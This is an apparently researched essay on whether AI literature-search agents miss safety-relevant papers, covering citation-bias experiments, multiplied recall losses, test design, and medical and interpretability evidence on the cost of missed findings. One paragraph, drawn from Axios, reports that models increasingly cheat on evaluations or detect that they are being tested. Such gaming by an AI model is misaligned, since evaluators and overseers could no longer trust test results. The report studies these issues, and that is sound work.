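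They tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic using 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. To keep the tested models from favouring famous work, they kept the papers' titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, reassigned the years, and hid the venues and citation counts. They gave every model the same 120 prompts, each containing 30 randomly chosen papers and a request for a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them.

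The most-cited tenth of the papers got between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with about 15.6% if the model had chosen papers at random. Each model left between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers uncited, although each paper appeared in about 30 prompts. A paper with a one-in-three chance of being cited in each prompt would go uncited in all 30 only about once in 190,000 cases.

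The models largely shared these preferences, with an average correlation of 0.65 between pairs of models. The correlation was almost as high for models from different companies as for models from the same company. The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work, such as a paper on detecting objects in 3D.

Alemohammad and colleagues then had models reword all the titles and abstracts. GPT-5 mini still preferred the same papers, so it was responding to their content rather than to particular phrases. Overall, content explained about 90% of the variation in its preferences. About 5% came from the invented details, mostly the authors' surnames. The experiment doesn't show whether the models had absorbed human citation habits in training or had developed a common idea of what a citable paper looks like.

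Using several models helps less than one might hope. The researchers measured how much more a model's reference lists overlapped than expected by chance, and how much of this excess remained when they combined models.

| Source of the citations | Excess overlap remaining |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 100% |
| Even mixture of all eleven | 72% |
| Best single model | 60% |
| Best mixture | 55% |

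The best mixture used only the three models with the weakest preferences and was slightly better than the best of them alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping the most predictable models.

Eight experts in the subject did the same task for 53 of the prompts. They gave 18.9% of their citations to the top tenth of papers, almost exactly the 18.7% expected by chance for that smaller set. On the same prompts, the models gave the top tenth between 24.5% and 31.9%. The models had also written text, while the experts had only selected papers, but the concentration remained when the researchers reran the models and asked only for a list.

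There were few experts, and one of them completed 41 of the 53 prompts. The researchers calculate that the test could have missed a shared preference among the experts up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's. The result is also harder to interpret because one person made most of the choices. If eight people had contributed equally, their different tastes might have cancelled out, but one person's choices should reflect that person's taste, and these showed no stable preference. This expert may have judged each set of 30 papers on its own terms, or the papers may all have seemed about equally citable, making the choice close to arbitrary.

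The experiment shows that the models' choices were predictable, but not that they were bad, because the task had no right answer. It also covered only one topic. In trial runs without the ten-citation limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were no more concentrated than chance would produce. A safety tool that keeps every paper above some standard, rather than a fixed number such as ten a week, may therefore avoid much of the problem, though its users would have more to read.

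The shared preference may be weaker for papers that AI systems write. In a further experiment, eight of the models wrote papers that were added to the pool over 12 rounds, until real papers were a small minority. When a real paper appeared, the models cited it 63% of the time in the last round, up from 33% in the first. Each model still favored certain AI-written papers, but the models no longer agreed much on which ones. The correlation between their choices was 0.20 for AI-written papers and 0.68 for real ones.

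### How losses multiply

An agent can lose a safety-relevant result when it searches, screens the papers it finds, or chooses which papers to mention. Suppose 100 capabilities papers contain results that safety researchers need, and the agent has the invented success rates below.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Search retrieves the paper | 60% | 60 |
| Screening keeps it | 80% | 48 |
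| The final summary includes it | 50% | 24 |

The agent loses no more than half of the remaining papers at each stage, but its overall recall is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24%. For every 100 relevant papers, improving the screening from 80% to 95% would find only four or five more, while improving the search from 60% to 90% would find 12 more.

Ding and colleagues measured similar losses in real searches, using a ranking score instead of recall. The score gives more credit for the most relevant papers and for placing them near the top, and a perfect list scores 1. Claude Opus 5 could have scored 0.480 if it had submitted the best papers from its searches in the best order. The papers it selected could have scored 0.386 in the best order, but its actual lists scored 0.284. For every model tested, the largest loss came from the search.

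Multiplying recall figures from separate tests of search and screening can be misleading, because some papers are easy at both stages. Suppose that 50 of 100 safety-relevant papers mention safety in the abstract and always get through both. The search retrieves only 20% of the other 50, and screening keeps 60% of any that reach it. Tested separately on all 100 papers, the search would have a recall of 60% and screening 80%, which multiply to 48%. In fact, 56 papers would get through both stages, all 50 of the easy ones and six of the others, so recall would be 56% overall but only 12% for papers that don't mention safety in the abstract.

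Two agents that each find 24% of the papers would together find about 42% (1 − 0.76²) if their misses are independent, but only 24% if they find the same papers. Different models tend to choose the same papers, so two agents would probably find between 24% and 42%. A person may be a better partner for an agent than another model is, as in the gaze study.

### A fair test for safety-relevant results

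The most direct test would mix capabilities papers that people later recognised as relevant to safety with other papers from the same month. A tool would have to pick out the safety-relevant ones using only information available at the time.

Safety papers' reference lists can supply candidates, if someone checks whether the safety paper relied on a cited finding or merely used a model or dataset. Another option is to follow Kim and colleagues and ask safety researchers which papers changed their projects or could have done so. At least two people should judge each candidate independently, given how often ETO's labellers disagreed on the easier question of what a paper is about.

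If the irrelevant papers in a test come from the same month and arXiv category as the relevant ones, a tool can't identify the relevant ones by date or by trends in their field. The irrelevant papers should also greatly outnumber the relevant ones, as they do in practice, or the test would overstate the tool's precision.

What a model learned in training is harder to control, because its training data may include later discussions showing that a paper turned out to matter. Kim and colleagues therefore used models whose training data ended before any of the projects appeared, which limited their main comparison to older models such as GPT-4.1 and o3. Ding and colleagues restricted agents' searches by date but couldn't control what the models had already learned. To test the newest models fairly, researchers would need papers whose relevance became clear only in the past few months, and there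 may not be many.

Some papers, including some on pretraining, became relevant to safety only through a later discovery. For these, the testers could run the tool twice, first with the literature available on the publication date and then with the later discovery added. A miss in the first run shouldn't count against the tool. Finding the paper in the second run would show that the tool can connect results across papers.

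The testers could also vary whether the tool reads only the abstract or the whole paper with its appendices, and whether it gets a general instruction to look for safety-relevant results or a list of specific questions. If recall rose sharply with the full text, the abstracts lacked information the tool needed. If recall rose only with specific questions, the tool could find the evidence but had trouble identifying its relevance to safety. The testers should also report recall separately for papers whose abstracts mention safety and for the rest.

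Suppose the test contains 60 relevant papers and 6,000 others, and a tool finds 45 of the relevant ones but also wrongly keeps 5% of the others. Its recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The 300 apparent false alarms reduce its precision to 13%. For comparison, safety researchers should screen a sample of the same papers under the same conditions.

The test would still be too easy, because it could include only results that somebody had eventually noticed, and those are probably easier to find than results everyone has overlooked. Experts could look for overlooked results in the 300 apparent false alarms, which would take about 100 hours at 20 minutes per paper. Any they found would count in the tool's favour and would also give the field results it had missed.

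## What missed findings cost the field

The harm a missed paper does depends on what people do without it. Suppose nobody who works on monitoring reads the appendix table in the invented paper *Faster Answers through Hidden Reasoning*. Another team may spend six months running the same comparison. A company may keep relying on written reasoning long after the table gave it a reason to stop. A reviewer who has seen only the more encouraging papers may draw the wrong conclusion. And if a paper in another field explains how to read a model's internal states, the two papers together may contain a remedy that nobody proposes because nobody has read both.

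The best evidence on all four costs comes from medicine and the study of science, because researchers in those fields can follow one question through decades of publications.

### Repeated work

A clinical trial exposes patients to risk, so its organisers should know what earlier trials of the same treatment found. Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, measured how often trial reports cite earlier trials on the same question. They identified related trials using 227 meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of several studies. Each meta-analysis included at least four trials, and together they covered 1,523 trials published between 1963 and 2004. Robinson and Goodman expected a report to cite an earlier trial only if that trial had been published more than a year before the report.

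The median report cited 21% of the earlier trials. The figure was 24% when counting participants instead of trials, so authors were not just citing the largest ones. Of the 1,101 reports with at least five earlier trials to cite, 254 cited none and 257 cited only one. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many earlier trials there were. Citing two trials covers half of a literature of four and a tenth of a literature of 20.

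Robinson and Goodman could not find out why the citations were missing, and they acknowledge that authors may have used the uncited trials in planning. Science News' *Citation amnesia* distinguishes authors who were unaware of earlier work from those who pretended to be, to look like pioneers. A better search tool would help only those who were unaware.

Trial protocols are written before the results are in, so they give some evidence of how trials are planned. In *The citation of relevant systematic reviews and randomised trials*, 41% of published protocols cited a review or trial that had informed the design. Some of the other 59% may have described the first trials of their kind, but most probably did not.

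Citation habits have improved since then. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* covers 4,003 trials and found that the share citing a systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% since 2020. A single review can summarize dozens of trials, so citing one is more useful than citing two trials at random. Small trials and industry-funded trials were less likely to cite a review. *Justification of research using systematic reviews continues to be inconsistent*, a review of many such studies, still finds the practice uneven.

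None of these figures shows how much of the repetition was wasted. Some repetition is necessary, because a single trial can easily be wrong. To identify waste, someone has to work out when the evidence became good enough.

### Late uptake

Researchers can do this with a *cumulative meta-analysis*, which recalculates the combined result each time a new trial appears. Trials of life-saving treatments often report an odds ratio, the odds of dying with the treatment divided by the odds without it. In the simplest version of the method,

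ln(combined odds ratio) = Σ(wᵢ × ln ORᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

where ORᵢ is the odds ratio in trial i and wᵢ is one divided by the variance of its logarithm, so that precise trials count for more. The standard error of the combined logarithm is 1 ÷ √Σwᵢ, which shrinks as trials accumulate.

*Accumulating Research* (Clarke, Brice and Chalmers, 2014) collected 50 reports containing more than 1,500 of these analyses. One of its main examples is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients gave a combined odds ratio of 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.92. By 1988, researchers had run 25 more trials with another 34,542 patients, which narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate. Meanwhile, medical textbooks left out strong evidence that some heart attack treatments were helpful and others lethal.

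By a rough calculation, the delay could have led to about 490 avoidable deaths among the 34,542 later trial patients. This assumes that half of them received no streptokinase and that 12% of untreated patients die, a rate that an odds ratio of 0.74 lowers to about 9.2%. There were far more patients outside the trials.

But reading the existing papers would not have been enough in the streptokinase case. Nobody had published the combined result in 1973, and even the term "meta-analysis" dates from 1976. A cardiologist who had read all eight papers would still have had to combine their results, even with a tool that found every relevant paper.

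Hindsight also makes the early evidence look more decisive than it was. If researchers test the combined results for a useless treatment at the 5% level after each of five equal-sized trials, they will get a significant result at some point about 14% of the time. *Evidence of surgical outcomes fluctuates over time* notes that some significant combined results disappeared when larger, better trials arrived. A careful doctor in 1973 could reasonably have asked for one more large trial, but asking for 25 more would have been hard to justify.

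Clarke and colleagues give a similar example from heart surgery, where the drug aprotinin reduces the need for blood transfusions. The combined estimate had settled by June 1992, after 12 trials and about 2,500 patients. By June 2002, more than 8,000 patients had taken part, and the conclusion was the same.

The most serious harm they mention is infant deaths, which far outweigh the money wasted on unnecessary studies. They write that if researchers had kept combining the studies of sudden infant death, the danger of putting babies to sleep on their fronts would have been recognised at least a decade earlier, and parents could have avoided tens of thousands of deaths.

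These cases don't show how common such delays are. Clarke and colleagues set out to collect examples and explicitly did not estimate the share of trials that were unnecessary. People are also more likely to publish a cumulative meta-analysis when it reveals something striking.

### Wrong conclusions from partial evidence

A reader who finds only the first few studies of a treatment will often think it works better than it does. Clarke and colleagues cite an analysis of 85,000 meta-analyses in which early trials tended to overestimate effects. The first aprotinin trial, with 22 patients, gave an odds ratio of 0.03 for needing a transfusion, which suggested that the drug almost eliminated the need. The final combined odds ratio was 0.34, which is still a large benefit but about 11 times the first trial's figure.

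Reading all the research on a question sometimes reveals that nobody knows the answer. Over 23 years, researchers ran 16 trials of steroids for traumatic brain injury, all too small to show whether the drugs increased or reduced deaths. A systematic review exposed the uncertainty, and a very large trial then found that steroids increased deaths. Doctors who knew only a few of the small trials might have thought the question was closer to being settled than it was.

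Which papers a reader misses can matter more than how many. Suppose ten studies test a safeguard, and four find that it works while six find that it fails. A reader who misses half of them at random will see, on average, two successes and three failures, the same ratio as in the full set. Now suppose another reader finds 90% of the successes, because their authors advertise them, but only 40% of the failures. That reader will see, on average, 3.6 successes and 2.4 failures. That is one more study than the first reader sees, but 60% of them favour the safeguard, compared with 40% of the full set.

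### Links that nobody makes

Two bodies of research can each contain half of an idea without anyone putting the halves together. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge". His best-known example links fish oil to Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers close in response to cold. One set of articles reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily and affects how vessels react, and another reported that blood flows less easily in people with Raynaud's. The two sets did not cite each other. In 1986, Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with the disease.

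*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes Swanson's method as searching the titles in each literature and listing the terms they share. If A affects B in one literature and B affects C in the other, A may affect C. He later used the method to connect magnesium with migraine.

Researchers at Albany Medical College tested fish oil on 32 patients in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Among those who took it, the median time before an attack in the cold rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not benefit. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson wrote that the trial supported his main point.

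The evidence is promising but thin. The researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the 11 patients with the primary form who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. They reported a p-value of 0.05, but a standard exact test on the same counts gives about 0.16. In the abstract, they justify the trial by fish oil's known effect on blood vessels and don't mention Swanson. The Albany team may have made the connection without him, in which case his method saved the field a year or two at most.

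Swanson's success is also hard to repeat. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything that might have a hidden link to Raynaud's by the number of shared connections, fish oil came 1,025th. Someone who spent ten minutes on each candidate would have needed about 170 hours to reach it. A more elaborate score put it at 1,512th. Magnesium ranked higher on the migraine list, at 166th and 458th under the two scores. The literature contains many possible links, and most of the work is deciding which ones deserve a trial.

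### Papers recognised late

Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly becomes important. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers from more than a century. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell below the line in between:

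B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) ÷ max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line, and the sum runs from publication to the year with the most citations. A paper whose yearly citations rise steadily from 0 to 20 over five years scores 0. A paper with no citations until it gets 20 in its fifth year scores 40. If those 20 citations come in the tenth year instead, it scores 90.

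The scores ran continuously from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties, so late recognition is a matter of degree and not a rare accident. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. This fits Swanson's idea that useful results often sit unread in another field's literature.

Yet many of these papers were not missed findings. The second paper on the list, from 1958, describes a method for making graphite oxide. Hardly anyone needed the method until physicists isolated graphene and chemists wanted to make it, and the paper's citations took off a few years later, in 2007. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with many variables, "awoke" in 2002 by this measure, but statisticians had been using the technique for decades without citing him.

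Citation histories also can't identify valuable papers that nobody has rediscovered, because their citations look the same as those of papers that deserve their obscurity. According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (Van Raan, 2015), a paper's chance of awakening from a deep sleep falls rapidly the longer it has slept.

### Did interpretability researchers repeat earlier work?

The medical figures don't transfer directly to AI safety. Dozens of trials can test the same drug, but AI models change every few months, so a safety team that repeats an old experiment on a new model may learn something. A result that goes unread for 15 years will probably concern models that nobody uses anymore. But a six-month delay may matter more in AI than in cardiology.

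The best-documented complaints about repeated work in AI safety concern interpretability. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 works and called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive". Stephen Casper of MIT, who co-wrote the survey, argued more specifically in a series of 2023 forum posts that safety researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed work from outside their community. He attributed this partly to senior people advising newcomers to start projects instead of reading. Work from the safety community made up a significant part of only four of the survey's 21 topics.

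His main example is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars, which make it hard to tell what a network is doing. By 2012, researchers were studying "entangled" representations, in which a network mixes different kinds of information across its neurons. A 2016 paper on words with several meanings used the term "superposition". Chris Olah and colleagues, whose work began much of the safety community's interpretability research, described such neurons in 2017 and called them "polysemantic" in 2020. Many papers followed that used the new name.

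Casper also objected to a 2022 paper on making neurons compete so that each would have a clearer meaning. He noted that competition between neurons was an old idea and that a famous image-recognition network had used a version of it in 2012. In replies posted as scasper, he wrote that the work on polysemanticity had caused harmful confusion and insularity. He said that the terminology had confused and limited him, and that the older literature had produced useful methods that safety researchers had not matched.

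*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a longer history that partly supports him. Language processing researchers had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016 and had a popular workshop by 2018. Safety researchers who had started with image models moved to language models in 2021, mostly without engaging with the researchers already studying them. *Activation patching* copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A well-known guide credited it to a 2022 paper, but two groups had used it in 2020. Tutorials often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers had little reason to look further back.

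Several people disputed Casper's charge. One replied that academics always complain that others haven't cited their favourite work, that nobody can read everything, and that two groups working on the same topic are rarely doing the same technical thing. This critic asked for an example of someone claiming as new what another paper already contained, or of needless confusion. Another commenter defended reinvention, arguing that a new description can help people see implications they missed in what they had read, and that working out a method again teaches more than copying it. Casper accepted that reframing can be productive but didn't think it had been in this case.

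### Overlap and cost

We can say that overlap harmed research only if an earlier finding would have helped a later team, the team didn't know about it, and the team lost something as a result. None of the interpretability cases clearly meets all three conditions.

| Case | Earlier work | Did the later team know? | Shown cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons | Research on entanglement from 2012 | Yes, in Casper's view | Confusion, which Casper reports from experience |
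| Competing neurons | An image-recognition network from 2012 | Unclear | None |
| Activation patching | Two papers from 2020 | Unclear | Credit went to the wrong paper |

Casper himself thinks Olah's team knew about the research on entanglement. They mention it in their 2020 article, without a citation, and note that it tended to deal with a different kind of model. The team did not miss the finding, but younger researchers who learned only the new vocabulary and never searched for the old terms may have.

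Some of the alleged duplication is also different work on the same question. One commenter compared finite factored sets, a theory of causality popular on the forum, with academic research on how to choose causal variables. When someone else asked where the academic work contained the theory, the commenter agreed that the frameworks were different and said they shared only a motivating question.

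Missed findings most plausibly harmed the field in its work on *probes*, small models that researchers train to read information from a larger model's internal states. Researchers might, for example, train a probe to detect when a model's answer contradicts what it has stored as true. By 2018, language researchers had found that badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, because the probes were learning the task by themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many of the old criticisms also apply to newer safety work with probes. They also quote a complaint that one 2023 paper ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and stronger methods to compare against.

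If a team skips a known control, it may trust a lie detector that doesn't work. If it leaves out a stronger competing method, its own will look better than it is. But Saphra and Wiegreffe don't identify a safety result that failed for either reason. Someone could look for one by rerunning the experiments in the most-used safety papers on probes with the controls that earlier papers recommended, and counting how many results still hold.

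A later forum commenter went further, saying that the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into separate features, were unsurprising to anyone who had read the wider literature on explaining AI. Räuker and colleagues do cite a relevant proof that no method can separate features without supervision unless it makes assumptions about the model and the data. But sparse autoencoders do make such an assumption, that only a few features are active at once. The proof is therefore a reason to test that assumption, but it doesn't show that the method would fail.

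So interpretability provides good evidence of isolation and overlap but weak evidence of lost time or unsafe decisions. Lost time is hard to document in any field, since people seldom write up a project they would not have started had they known about earlier findings. Even so, the evidence is much more specific in medicine, where Clarke and colleagues can name the drug, the year and the number of patients.

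### Why missed papers may matter little

Important results tend to appear more than once. Two groups applied activation patching to language models in 2020. In 2019, three groups reported that attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another, reflected grammar. A researcher who missed one of these papers had a good chance of finding another. If the field overlooks a useful idea, researchers may also reinvent it later, which duplicates work but still gives the field the idea.

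Clarke and colleagues describe a study of 65 medical meta-analyses that offers some support too. The median number of trials needed to get within 10% of the final estimate was only four, so a reader who had found four trials of twenty would often have had roughly the right answer. But the study's researchers pointed out that nobody can tell in advance which answers will still change.

Researchers also learn about results outside papers. Until mid-2023, safety researchers shared most of their interpretability work on forums, in chat groups and at workshops, where a result could reach colleagues within days. But Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many language researchers didn't know this community existed, and the safety researchers may have taken the language researchers' silence for lack of interest. Informal channels work well for people who belong to them, but they are least likely to carry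 results between communities, where the overlooked links and many of the late-recognised papers come from.

### When several papers report the same result

Suppose a search misses 20% of relevant papers. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a result that appears in n papers is 0.2ⁿ. For three papers, that is 0.8%.

The misses may instead have a common cause. In the extreme case, the search finds either all the papers on a result or none of them, so the chance of missing the result stays at 20% however many papers report it. In a more realistic case, between this and independent misses, every paper on 10% of results might use terms the search doesn't include. For the other 90% of results, the search might miss each paper independently with a probability of 11.1%. The overall miss rate is still 20% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111), but the chance of missing a result reported in n papers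 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111ⁿ.

| Papers reporting the result | Independent misses | Partly shared misses | Fully shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

Out of 1,000 results that each appear in three papers, the search would miss about 8, 101 or 200. A validation study that reported only the 20% miss rate for papers would not distinguish these cases.

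Repeated searches seem likely to miss the same papers when looking for the results that safety researchers most need help finding. Someone who searched for "superposition" could have missed every paper on entanglement. A safety search can miss many capabilities papers for the same reason, which is that they never mention safety, and different AI models tend to favour the same papers. Repeating a search therefore helps catch papers missed through carelessness but does little to find those that every search misses for the same reason.

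Even if missing one paper doesn't make a reader more likely to miss the next, the next paper takes time to appear. Suppose a new paper reports the same result every six months, and a reader has an 80% chance of finding each one. A reader who misses the first paper will learn of the result 7.5 months later on average. Averaged over all results, including those found immediately, the delay is only 1.5 months. Either delay is trivial for a theory that will matter in ten years, but 7.5 months may be longer than the working life of the model a team is testing.

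### Testing time, compute and access

People who test models before release mostly complain about other shortages. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large evaluations before release. Larger tests also need more computing power, and models increasingly cheat or detect that they are being tested.

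Good test material is expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a realistic hacking benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for twenty. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, says testers face short deadlines and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so they have to stay on good terms with the companies.

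None of the testers Axios quotes blames unread papers. But reading and testing capacity can partly substitute for each other. Suppose an evaluation needs 5,000 runs, and a tester can make 100 a day for five days. Reading an overlooked paper that describes how to get the same information from 500 runs would make the evaluation possible. If no such paper exists, only more access will help. Short deadlines also leave less time to look for such a paper.

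Access to strong models seems to help research get noticed. The forum analyst who rated how much 477 safety papers depended on frontier models found that researchers at the leading AI companies contributed to 36% of the papers with known affiliations but 52% of the most-cited ones. Better access could explain the difference, but these companies also have more computing power, larger staffs and more famous names. Work on controlling and monitoring models relied most on frontier models, but even in that subfield only 8.9% of papers needed one.

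Barak comes closest to ranking the obstacles. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he says the worst news is that society and governments are not getting ready for AI. This is his intuition, and he doesn't discuss missed papers.

No study seems to have compared the harm from missed findings with the harm from too little testing time, computing power or access. Most reports of each shortage come from the people affected by it. Testers notice a cap on their usage every day, but researchers can't report missing a paper they have never heard of. Anyone judging by complaints would therefore underestimate the harm from missed findings, even if it were large.

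A literature search may still be worthwhile for a single project, whatever the field's main constraint is. If a careful search takes 20 hours and the project would take 1,000, searching saves time on average when there is more than a 2% chance of finding that somebody has already done the work. To rank the constraints across the field, a funder could randomly assign teams to receive a thorough literature search, extra computing power or earlier access to models, and have independent judges compare the results a year later.
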